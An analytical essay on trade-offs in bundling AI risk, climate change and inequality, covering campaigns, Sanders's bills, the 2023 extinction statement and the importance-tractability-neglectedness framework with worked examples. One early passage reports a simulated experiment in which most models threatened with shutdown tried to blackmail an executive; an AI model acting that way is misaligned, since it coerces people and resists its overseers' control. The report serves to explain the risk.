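# Bundling AI risk with climate change and inequality: trade-offs in cross-cause prioritisation

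## What it means to bundle AI risk with climate change and inequality

Bundling means treating several causes as one in a message, a coalition, a law or a budget. A cause is a problem to which people give money, work or political effort. Campaigners, legislators and scholars disagree about whether the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, climate change and economic inequality belong together. Some see the three as a single agenda. Others think that each cause does better alone, or that money should go wherever the next dollar does the most good.

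A donor with a fixed sum can fund either one cause or a programme that works on all three. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, assesses the causes separately in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It compares problems by their size and by how little money they already receive, so its ranking treats them as competitors.

In its *Action Alert*, the Rachel Carson Council, an American environmental organisation, asks readers to back the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill to pause construction of the computing centres that run AI. The alert raises concerns about strained power grids, utility bills, scarce water and fossil fuels, but not the possibility that AI escapes human control. The group therefore connects climate change and household bills to a campaign about AI without addressing AI risk itself.

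Legislators must also decide what goes into a single bill. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has put his AI proposals in more than one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed another bill, which would ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules.

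### The three causes

AI risk is the danger that advanced AI causes catastrophe through loss of control, misuse or extreme concentration of power. It is distinct from harms that AI already causes, such as spreading propaganda or repeating old biases. Many people who work on AI risk regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) sets out the usual argument about control, which is that a system can be dangerous without being hostile if it ranks some other goal above human wellbeing and can act on it. Chatonsky cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic put sixteen models in a simulated office and threatened them with shutdown. A majority tried to blackmail the executive responsible. The experiment shows that this behaviour is possible,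 but not how often it would occur outside a simulation. Chatonsky also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10–20%. That figure is one expert's judgement, with no record of past cases to check it against.

Climate change is much better measured. Greenhouse gases, mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, have already warmed the world by roughly 1.4°C since preindustrial times, as Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the United Nations Environment Programme's latest projections, which are 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, 2.6°C if governments carry out their pledges and then keep up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero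 targets. The pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while the UN's pathway with the least overshoot of 1.5°C requires a cut of 45%. Partial success still helps because the harm grows gradually as warming increases, and five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate add around 0.1°C to peak warming. On whether climate change is an existential risk, 80,000 Hours reads the scientific consensus as saying that it will do extreme damage but is unlikely to end civilisation.

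Unlike AI risk and climate change, economic inequality is a condition rather than a forecast. People disagree about how much of it is tolerable and about whether it is bad in itself or because of its effects. They also use the word for at least three different things, and arguments for bundling often depend on which one the speaker means.

### Three things called inequality

Inequality can mean the gap in wealth between countries, such as between a low-lying island state and the United States. This kind of inequality is closely tied to climate change. The Conversation's *Earth's existential threats* cites an estimate that desertification, land degradation and extreme weather have increased international inequality by 25% in fifty years. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5°C Warming Target, UN Declares* reports a projection that a sea-level rise of five to ten centimetres by 2050 will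 double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific. Neither argument involves AI. Someone who cares mostly about global poverty therefore has a reason to combine it with climate work, but would need a further argument to add AI risk.

Inequality can also mean gaps in income and wealth within one country. AI relates more easily to this kind of inequality, through jobs and ownership of the profits, and climate policy relates to it through energy prices. But the causes in such a bundle can conflict. Sanders's wealth fund would get its money from the stock of AI companies, while his other bill would ban the product that some of those companies are trying to build. A legislator can want both, but a public that relies on income from AI shares has a reason to dislike measures that lower their price. A fund for American citizens would also do little for the island state unless Congress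 spent some of it abroad.

The last meaning is concentrated power, where a few people or firms can make decisions for everyone else. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to accumulate power and wealth. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and effort, likewise traces AI's harms, existential or not, to the power of AI companies. The case for bundling AI risk with inequality is strongest under this meaning, though partly by definition, because AI risk already includes extreme concentration of power.

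Climate change fits this third meaning less well. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), the technology writer Paris Marx links the two by saying that companies that presented themselves as climate leaders around 2019 and 2020 have since abandoned their targets to build data centres, some with gas plants on site. But fossil fuels were the main cause of warming long before the AI boom, and most of the burning would continue even if a few technology firms were curbed. The case for funding flood protection in poor countries needs its own evidence, separate from evidence about the power of AI firms.

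### Message, coalition, law and budget

Bundling two causes requires them to share something, though what they share differs from case to case. Caring about both at once is not enough. Chatonsky, for example, rejects a choice between climate change and AI, but he proposes a new scientific panel for AI that is modelled on the UN's climate panel and separate from it.

The causes may share only a message, such as one that blames the same opponent for all of them. In November 2026 Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres and wrote that Americans did not want "Big Tech oligarchs wrecking the environment, gutting jobs and threatening humanity's future", according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*.

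In a coalition, organisations with different priorities back a common demand. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an advocacy article in Common Dreams, reports that more than 500 organisations have joined the campaign group Food & Water Watch's call for a moratorium. The article also calls for a ban on superintelligence, but its count covers only the moratorium and doesn't show that all of these organisations want the ban.

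In law, bundling means putting several causes into one measure, so that legislators must accept or reject them together. The best-known example is the Green New Deal, a 2019 proposal in the US Congress that tied emissions cuts to jobs and social guarantees. It covered climate change and inequality but not AI risk.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University comes close to bundling the three causes in one budget. The Uniting Church in Australia's *The future of humanity* lists artificial intelligence, environmental breakdown, and global justice and inequality among the centre's six core research areas. If a donor made an unrestricted gift to such a centre, the centre would decide how much each subject got.

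Evidence about one of these forms of bundling may not apply to another, because each involves different trade-offs. A reader can agree with a sentence that names three problems without giving anything up. A coalition can split when its members are offered different concessions. For example, an environmental group might settle for clean power at data centres, which would do nothing for a group worried about extinction. A law needs votes, and each added chapter can attract supporters but also give others a reason to block the whole law. The conflict is clearest in a budget, where a dollar spent on flood defences can't be spent on AI research, even if leaflets pairing the two causes were popular.

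For example, Sanders's Senate speech of 2 December 2026, covered in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), ranged from human extinction to lost jobs, privacy, children's wellbeing and democratic institutions, but the bill he planned to reintroduce in January was the one on superintelligence and other advanced systems. A poll showing that the speech was popular would not show whether a bill covering all those subjects could pass.

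### The 2023 statement on extinction

People who group causes also choose which ones to leave out. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but did not mention climate change or inequality. The signatories included Hinton, the heads of three leading AI companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), the climate scientist Alan Robock and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

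McKibben's signature matters because signing risked drawing attention away from the climate, his own cause. When Meyer (2023) asked him about this in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped that it might deal with one of these challenges in time. He was evidently willing to accept the risk.

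The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Meyer's magazine that longer statements can lose their core message and that people might object to small details. That explains why the statement is short, but not why it names pandemics and nuclear war. Readers guessed at the reasons in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought climate change was a poor comparison because far more actors cause it and it unfolds slowly, whereas an AI disaster could be abrupt. Another expected the comparison to draw attacks from the American left, who would see a lack of concern for the climate, and from the right, who would conclude that AI risk was as political as climate change. A third was surprised by the omission and argued that climate change was the one major risk the world was handling well, so a promise to treat AI like pandemics and nuclear war was not very reassuring.

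Lazar and colleagues objected on the same day. They pointed out that catastrophic climate change, which the statement left out, had very likely already begun, and asked whether extinction from AI was equally pressing. They added that existing AI systems were already doing harm and were sure to worsen inequality. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks had himself listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks to deal with alongside extinction, so the disagreement was over what belonged in the one sentence that newspapers would print. The words "such as" left room for other risks, though a reader who saw only two examples could reasonably think the choice was deliberate.

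### The rival claims and the evidence that bears on them

The main argument for bundling is that the three problems share causes and opponents, so people will achieve more by working on them together than separately. The main argument against it is that a problem loses money, attention or clarity when it is bundled with others, and that an extra dollar does far more good on some problems than on others.

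Supporters disagree about what to bundle. The Conversation's article argues that racial, gender, economic and political inequalities worsen every catastrophic threat and block action on it. An essay in TIME argues more narrowly for addressing the present and future harms of AI together. It mentions climate change only as a comparison, since societies have to deal with air pollution now and prevent worse weather later. Opponents also differ. 80,000 Hours gives less weight to climate change because it thinks other threats are more likely to end civilisation. Marx, in the Democracy Now! interview, calls talk of AI wiping out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and a distraction from real harms. He would presumably keep climate and labour together and drop AI risk.

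Theory can establish under what conditions bundling would pay. Suppose that separate campaigns would achieve results *a*, *c* and *q* on AI, climate and inequality, and that the same people with the same money would achieve *a′*, *c′* and *q′* by working jointly. Bundling raises the total if

*a′* + *c′* + *q′* > *a* + *c* + *q*.

Complementarity is the extra result that causes achieve by working together, and dilution is a loss to any one cause from sharing. Both can occur at once. Suppose each cause would achieve 10 alone, while a joint campaign would achieve 16 on AI and 9 on each of the others. The total rises from 30 to 34, but climate and inequality each achieve less than they would alone. Adding the results also requires a common unit, and it is far from obvious what unit could measure both a lower chance of extinction and a narrower wage gap.

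Estimates exist for the size of each problem, current spending on it, and what more spending might achieve. The ITN framework is one way to combine them, by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. The inputs vary in quality, as the contrast between Hinton's judgement and the UN's warming projections shows. Even good estimates of the three separate problems would not show whether a joint campaign gains or loses support.

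Researchers run experiments in which they randomly assign people to see different messages or policies. In a conjoint experiment, they randomly vary many features of a proposal and measure how each one changes support. Random assignment lets them attribute differences between the groups to the wording or contents, within the margin of error. However, the experiments record opinions usually given within minutes, by people who have not yet received a tax bill or heard the other side's advertisements.

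Political cases include the tax bills and the advertisements. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, points to civil rights, climate and gun rights as issues that campaigns pushed onto the political agenda, and to nearly 300 interest groups credited with a measurable policy outcome in the United States since 1945. That is decent evidence that public pressure can work. But a count of successes does not give the failure rate, and it does not by itself show whether groups won because they combined causes or because they refused to. When a bill that combines causes fails, the economy, the party in power and the skill of the bill's sponsors may all have contributed, and nobody can repeat the vote with one of the causes dropped from the bill.

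## How scale, neglectedness and tractability are used to compare causes

A donor choosing between AI risk, climate change and inequality would ideally know how much good one more dollar would do in each. Nobody can observe that directly, so the ITN framework splits the question into importance, tractability and neglectedness, which may be easier to estimate separately. Importance, or scale, is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets.

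Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs (later Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving), according to *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, redefined the three factors as quantities that can be multiplied together, and 80,000 Hours adopted his version. 80,000 Hours still scored solvability qualitatively until the change announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), which redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve.

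### The equation

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each factor is a ratio:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

The first ratio is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear in one numerator and one denominator, so they cancel, leaving marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. Hours of work can replace dollars throughout.

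Suppose problem A receives $10 million a year. Solving one percentage point of it does 2 units of good, and each 1% increase in funding solves 0.1 of a point. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so it does 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 units of good.

*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* acknowledges that few people who use the framework do this arithmetic with measured inputs. 80,000 Hours instead scores each factor on a scale where two extra points represent a tenfold increase, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A problem with $100 million of direct annual spending gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one with $10 billion gets 2. A problem gets 6 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 4 points if doubling the effort would solve only 1%.

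Scoring scale requires exchange rates between very different goods. The same scoring table gives equal weight to cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1%, saving 100 million years of healthy life each year, adding $10 trillion a year to world output in proportion to what people already have, and adding $300 billion a year to the incomes of the world's poorest two billion people. So a dollar that reaches this poorest group counts for about 33 times as much as a dollar of general growth, and someone who cares about inequality for its own sake might set the ratio higher. 80,000 Hours describes these exchange rates as extremely uncertain and sensitive to a person's values.

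It treats a gap of 4 points between two problems (a factor of 100) as reasonable grounds for preferring the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 3 or less as a close call. Its scores imply that working on some problems is 10,000 times more effective than working on others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large, because a very high score may contain a mistake and work that seems unimportant now can turn out to be useful.

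### Why existing spending matters

Neglectedness is in the equation because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the cheapest and most effective opportunities first, so later money has harder work to do. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. If *W* is the resources already committed and *X* is the percentage solved, then

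*X* = *a* ln *W* + constant,

where *a* is larger for easier problems. The slope of this curve is *a*/*W*. If each percentage point is worth *I*, the next dollar does *I* × *a*/*W* of good. A problem that receives twice as much money therefore offers half as much for the next dollar, if it is otherwise identical.

Problem A above fits this curve with *a* = 10. Problem B has the same *a* but receives $1 billion a year, and each percentage point solved is worth 50 units instead of 2. An extra $1 million raises B's resources by 0.1%, which solves 0.01 of a point and does 0.5 units of good. The same sum does about 2 units of good in A, roughly four times as much, even though B is 25 times as important. B would have to be more than 100 times as important as A for the extra money to do more good there.

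That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. One justification for the logarithm comes from an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Suppose a problem remains entirely unsolved until total spending reaches some threshold, and nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. If it is equally likely to lie within any doubling between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

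ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

The next dollar then adds a chance of 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)), which is again inversely proportional to the money already spent. If the limits *x* and *y* are $1 million and $1 billion, there are about ten doublings between them, and each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 million to $2 million therefore adds as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion. The expected outcome improves smoothly with spending, although the actual outcome is still a sudden jump.

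In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, extra effort should achieve one fifth as much after 1,000 units of work as after 200. When he assumed that people worked on all the problems in parallel, extra effort achieved about one quarter as much. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. He thought this gap probably came from the model, because real fields usually find more questions as they grow.

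The real-world evidence is more limited. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while the resources put into developing them have grown exponentially, as expected if returns are logarithmic, though he accepts that other causes may contribute. He also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's counts of first-rate contributors to scientific fields. The counts fitted a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones, where returns therefore diminish more slowly.

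Grantmakers don't use one curve for everything either. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy treated the returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default, but modelled the returns to the charities that GiveWell recommends with a flatter curve. On that curve the value of the next dollar falls as 1/*W*^0.375. The choice of curve is enough to reverse the comparison between A and B, if they differ only in importance and existing spending:

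| Shape of returns | Value of the next dollar falls as | Effect of 100 times more spending | Better choice for the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1/*W* | 100 times lower | A, by 4 to 1 |
| Square root | 1/*W*^0.5 | 10 times lower | B, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 1/*W*^0.375 | about 5.6 times lower | B, by about 4.4 to 1 |
| Linear | does not fall | none | B, by 25 to 1 |

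Anyone who argues that a dollar does a hundred times less good in a cause because it gets a hundred times more money is assuming the curve in the first row. The real curve is hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for estimating how research effort turns into results, warns that poor data, misidentified models and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make the estimates unreliable.

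If returns are logarithmic, tractability should differ less between problems than people often suppose. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, starts with a problem where doubling the resources solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. Kwa thinks that much effort would solve more than 10% of most solvable problems. A problem ten times more tractable would be fully solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Scale and neglectedness would then determine most rankings. But Kwa exempts problems that may be impossible, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or whose returns aren't logarithmic, and people disagree about whether AI risk is one of these.

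### Replacing neglectedness with leverage

The standard definitions work badly for a problem with linear returns, such as removing a heap of rubbish at a fixed price per lorryload. Each extra dollar removes the same amount of rubbish. But tractability is measured by the effect of a 1% increase in spending, and 1% of a larger budget is a larger sum. Measured tractability therefore rises with spending, even though the job has not become easier.

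MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a version that avoids this. Let *W₀* be the total resources that would solve the problem and *X₀* the value of *X* that counts as a full solution, which is 100 if *X* is a percentage. They write the progress made by the next dollar as

d*X*/d*W* = (*X₀*/*W₀*) × [(d*X*/d*W*) / (*X₀*/*W₀*)].

They treat the first factor, the average progress per dollar over the whole job, as tractability. The factor in square brackets, which they call leverage, is how much more the next dollar achieves than the average one. Multiplying importance by tractability and leverage gives the good done per extra dollar, as before.

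Suppose a full solution costs $500 million, so each million solves an average of 0.2 percentage points of the problem. If the next million would solve a whole point, leverage is 5. With linear returns, leverage is always 1, however much anyone has spent. With increasing returns, it starts below 1 and rises. A campaign that must spend its first $100 million on recruiting and training before it achieves much has leverage near zero at first, even if the whole $500 million is an excellent investment. Scoring the same campaign on neglectedness alone would make the first dollar look the most valuable.

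The inputs to this more general version are harder to find. Existing spending can often come from budgets, but *W₀* requires an estimate of what it would cost to solve the whole problem, and there is no agreed point at which inequality is solved. MacAskill and colleagues allow a benchmark in place of a full solution, so a donor could use, say, halving the poverty rate. But leverage also contains d*X*/d*W*, the slope the donor wanted to know. The leverage version therefore describes returns better, but neglectedness remains the more practical guess for someone who knows little beyond the size of the budget.

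### Disputes over neglectedness

People who use the framework informally can easily count neglectedness twice. For example, they may mark climate change down on neglectedness because governments already spend heavily on it, then mark it down again on tractability because the field is so well funded that one more donor would make little difference. The numerical version avoids this when applied correctly, because tractability there means the progress made from a given percentage increase in resources, not from an extra dollar.

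Critics object that, because the units cancel, anyone who knew all three factors would already know the good done per dollar, so splitting the answer into three adds no information. That is true as algebra, but the parts may still be easier to estimate than the whole. For example, a person with no idea what $1,000 buys in AI safety research may have a defensible view about what would happen if the field doubled in size.

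The equation also breaks down when current spending is zero, because any sum is then an infinite percentage increase. Narrow definitions of a cause easily produce such cases. For example, a charity could define a cause as helping one poor person whom nobody has yet helped. That cause would be completely neglected, although helping this person would cost the same as helping their neighbour. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. It also warns against using one definition of a problem for scale and another for neglectedness.

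If a campaign on AI, climate and inequality counts the scale of all three problems, it must also count the spending on all three. Counting only AI safety's small budget would make the bundle look more neglected than it is.

Low spending is also a poor guide when other funders already allocate money well. If every funder had the same values and information, they would move money towards whichever cause had the highest *I* × *a*/*W* until the figures were equal. A cause ten times as promising as another would then have ten times the budget, and the next dollar would do the same good in either, so a new donor could not choose between them by comparing their budgets.

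Real funders differ in their values and information, so it matters why a cause gets so little funding. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Its main example is future generations, whose interests it thinks society badly undervalues. A donor who cares about something several times more than the average person should expect, by their own standards, to do several times as much good by working on it. This reply is strong when the disagreement is about values, but weaker when other funders might know something the donor doesn't. For example, governments might spend little on AI risk because voters care little about people not yet born, which would leave an opportunity for a donor who does care. But they might also have examined the available research and doubt that it would help, which would be evidence about tractability.

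A cause can also have too little funding for an extra dollar to be useful. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, reached this view after looking at obscure animal welfare problems, including the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody works on these problems, so a newcomer has to gather the basic knowledge, build an organisation without experienced staff and persuade donors that the problem exists. By contrast, someone who wanted to fund suicide hotlines could give to existing ones. A commenter on Kwa's article described a similar obstacle in adapting to extreme heat, where they had found no organisation to fund.

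Set-up costs mean that the first sum spent on a neglected cause may achieve very little, but they don't show that the cause is a bad choice. A reader of Šimčikas's article suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for a single dollar, since a large grant might pay the set-up costs and then get better returns. The same reader added that someone who divides money among several neglected causes may not get far past the set-up costs in any of them. A small funder who starts a programme on three problems at once runs this risk.

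Some critics would drop the framework wherever they can and directly estimate what a particular project would achieve per dollar. This avoids having to know the size of the whole problem, the total spending on it or the shape of the curve. It also compares specific projects that a donor can fund, rather than whole problems. 80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where good data exist, as in health, where economists calculate the cost of an additional year of healthy life. Comparing a health project with a climate project would also require deciding how many tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided are worth as much as a year of healthy life.

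The critics are right about cases like bed nets and cash transfers. But often nobody knows how to make a direct estimate for original research or political advocacy, and most work on AI risk falls into one of these categories. A reasonable procedure is to use scale and neglectedness to decide which causes deserve a closer look, then judge specific projects within them. 80,000 Hours does something similar, treating its scores as one consideration among several. In its current career guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, it still advises readers to begin with large, neglected problems.

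### When a bundle beats the best single cause

The framework assesses causes separately, so applying it to a bundle requires an extra term. Suppose a donor divides a budget among several causes in shares *s₁*, *s₂*, *s₃* and so on, which add up to 1. The marginal values of the causes are *v₁*, *v₂*, *v₃*. Without any interaction, an average dollar of this budget does *s₁v₁* + *s₂v₂* + *s₃v₃* of good, or Σ*sv* for short. Now suppose that complementarity multiplies the total by (1 + *k*). The bundle does more good than giving everything to the best cause only if

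(1 + *k*) Σ*sv* > the highest *v*.

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a bundle with no complementarity never scores higher than its best cause on this test. If dilution makes *k* negative, the bundle scores even lower.

In one hypothetical case, the next dollar is worth 10 in the best cause, 4 in another and 1 in the last. Equal shares give an average of 5, so joint work would have to more than double the total result (*k* > 1) for the bundle to beat funding only the best cause. If the values are instead 10, 8 and 6, the average is 8 and *k* need only exceed 0.25. The more the causes differ in value per dollar, the more joint work must add to justify a bundle.

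The required *k* also depends on which causes are in the bundle and how the money is divided. If the donor in the first case drops the weakest cause and divides the money equally between the other two, the average rises to 7 and the required *k* falls from 1 to 0.43. If the donor instead keeps all three and gives 80% to the best and 10% to each of the others, the required *k* is only about 0.18. But such unequal shares may also reduce the complementarity, because partners who receive only 10% may lend their names and do little else.

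A gap of 4 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, or a factor of 100, doesn't rule out bundling by itself. With values of 100, 1 and 1 and equal shares, the average is 34 and *k* must exceed 1.94. With three equal shares, the threshold for *k* is never above 2 as long as none of the causes does harm, because the average is at least a third of the best cause's value. When the gap is this large, almost all the good comes from the best cause, so bundling beats funding that cause alone only if a third of the money, spent alongside partners, would achieve nearly as much for it as the whole sum spent alone. That seems a lot to expect from a shared research centre. It is easier to imagine in politics, where partners may bring votes that money can't buy.

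A moderate gain from working on AI and inequality together could decide between two similar options, but the usual scores are far too coarse to detect it. On a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, doubling the result adds 0.6 of a point and a 25% improvement adds 0.2, while 80,000 Hours regards gaps of up to 3 points as close calls. It says that a problem's scale should ideally include the benefits that progress brings to other problems, but its scoring rule counts only the type of benefit where the effect is largest, because smaller ones hardly change a logarithmic score.

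Comparing with the highest *v* is also right only for a donor who is free to choose any cause, and many members of a coalition are not. A union will not become an AI research laboratory, and its staff would probably do the research badly if it did. With values of 10, 4 and 1, suppose three groups with equal budgets, each working on a different cause, pool their money and divide it equally among the causes. The average dollar in the pool does 5 units of good, which is more than two of the groups would have achieved alone, even with no complementarity. The group working on the best cause, however, goes from 10 units per dollar to 5. Because the total on these figures is unchanged, that group has good reason to refuse unless *k* is positive and it expects a share of the gain.

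Large donors may want to support several causes without bundling them. The values above apply to small additions and fall as a cause receives more money. If the best cause has $10 million and returns are logarithmic, its marginal value drops from 10 to 8 once it has received another $2.5 million. A donor with more than that should then begin funding a second cause whose next dollar is worth 8, whether or not the two causes help each other. 80,000 Hours recommends that large groups think in terms of such a portfolio. Separate grants to separate organisations would create one, so a diverse portfolio is not an argument for a joint campaign.

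### Political work and the smooth curve

The condition for a bundle assumes that each extra dollar adds a little progress. Political work often produces nothing for a long time and then a law, and the spending needed is rarely known in advance. Cotton-Barratt suggested that lobbying for systemic change might belong among his problems of unknown difficulty, where expected returns rise smoothly even though actual returns come in a jump. But they rise smoothly only because the difficulty is unknown. In the discussion of Kwa's article, one commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", which should be abandoned as we learn more about the problem. In the commenter's example of the COVID vaccine, raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while raising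 it from $100 billion to $200 billion clearly would have had one.

Campaigners often have some knowledge of this kind, such as how many votes a bill lacks. Suppose they know that passing a law takes about $10 million. Three groups with $4 million each will fail separately, but they will succeed if they pool their money behind one law that covers all their causes and costs no more to pass. Now suppose a single donor divides $12 million among three separate campaigns. All three fail, although the money was enough to win one. With the same figures, joining forces is the best choice for the groups and spreading out is the worst choice for the donor. A marginal value can't capture either case, because an extra dollar achieves nothing unless it takes a campaign over the threshold, where it achieves an enormous amount.

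The post *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that successful movements won through mass mobilisation and alliances, such as that between Quakers and evangelical Christians, and not because their causes were neglected. On that view, a crowded cause may be close to winning. A reader replies that time and money are finite, so an extra hour for a popular movement still has to be weighed against an hour for a neglected one. Both can be right, because an additional supporter helps a great deal when a movement is just short of the support it needs to win, and very little when it has already passed that point or is nowhere near it. The size of the movement alone doesn't show which case applies.

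When campaigners don't know how much spending it would take to pass a law, Cotton-Barratt's formula allows a rough comparison of separate and joint campaigns. Suppose there are three equally valuable laws, and passing any one of them could cost anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain the true cost. A $4 million campaign for one law has a chance of ln 4 / ln 100, or about 30%, so three such campaigns would pass 0.9 laws on average. If a joint law covering all three subjects were no harder to pass than one of them, a $12 million campaign for it would have a 54% chance, and its expected benefit would equal that of 1.6 separate laws. If the joint law were three times as hard to pass, costing between $3 million and $300 million, its chance would fall to 30% and its expected benefit to 0.9 laws, the same as for separate campaigns.

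On these assumptions, combining three laws is worthwhile only if the combined law is less than three times as hard to pass as a single one. If it is exactly three times as hard, the two approaches do equally well on average, but the joint campaign has a 70% chance of passing nothing, compared with about 34% for three separate campaigns that succeed or fail independently.

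## What the estimates say about AI risk, climate change and inequality

The estimates for the three causes use different units. Climate economists estimate the damage in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, AI researchers estimate the probability of catastrophe, and economists who study poverty estimate how much extra income improves a person's welfare. Using these to compare how much good the next dollar would do for each cause requires assumptions about the distant future, risk and how much an extra dollar matters to people at different incomes, and these assumptions often affect the ranking more than the data do.

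### How large each problem is

Geoffrey Hinton estimates a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 0.8 to 1.6 billion expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). If his estimate were 100 times too high, the figure would still be 8 to 16 million, though the true probability could be even lower. Chatonsky, who reports Hinton's estimate, accepts that the probability is more uncertain than for climate change and that experts dispute the mechanism. He still gives AI high priority because a loss of control might be irreversible and might come much sooner. Hinton's estimate also covers only extinction. If a small group used AI to seize permanent power without killing anyone, that would also be a catastrophe, but there is no agreed way to express it in deaths.

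Climate economists summarise damage in the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, starts from $195 a tonne in *Can Climate Change Be More Cost-Effective than the Best GHD Interventions?*, which compares climate donations with donations to global health and development (GHD). That figure comes from the GIVE model, which counts temperature-related deaths, rising seas, energy costs and lost crops. Readers of *Climate Mitigation is Overlooked by EA*, a post promoting the study to effective altruists, cite other estimates from about $66 to $1,200.

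Much of that range comes from how models treat warming's effect on economic growth. In GIVE and most similar models, a severe drought lowers output, which then grows from the lower level at the old rate. Some economists think warming slows growth itself. If warming cut annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, output after fifty years would be nearly 5% lower, and the gap would keep widening.

Projected climate deaths depend heavily on how rich people become. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Bill Gates cites a University of Chicago team whose projection fell by more than half when it allowed for the expected growth of poor countries over the century. The projections also depend on the choice of mortality study. One commenter on the post cites a critique by David Friedman, who replaced the study that GIVE relies on with another and cut the mortality part of the social cost of carbon from $90 a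 tonne to between $17 and $37.

The UN's projections of 2.1–2.8°C by 2100 are central estimates, and a large share of the expected damage may come from warming well above them. The manager of the Founders Pledge Climate Fund says that in the emissions scenarios behind the $195, temperatures keep rising for centuries, with a 25% chance of more than 4.5°C. He finds this implausible because it would require a rich and badly damaged 22nd-century world to keep failing to decarbonise. GIVE also leaves out tipping points, such as permafrost that goes on thawing by itself. Rethink Priorities adds 25% for eight of them, which it calls conservative.

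For inequality, economists usually begin with the idea that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. Under logarithmic utility, the welfare a person gets from an annual income *y* is

*u*(*y*) = ln *y*,

so one extra dollar adds 1/*y*. It adds 1/600 for someone on $600 a year and 1/60,000 for someone on $60,000, which makes it worth 100 times more to the poorer person. The ratio shrinks for larger sums. Moving $600 from the richer person to the poorer one doubles the lower income, a gain of ln 2 or about 0.69, and costs the richer person about 0.01. That is a ratio of 69.

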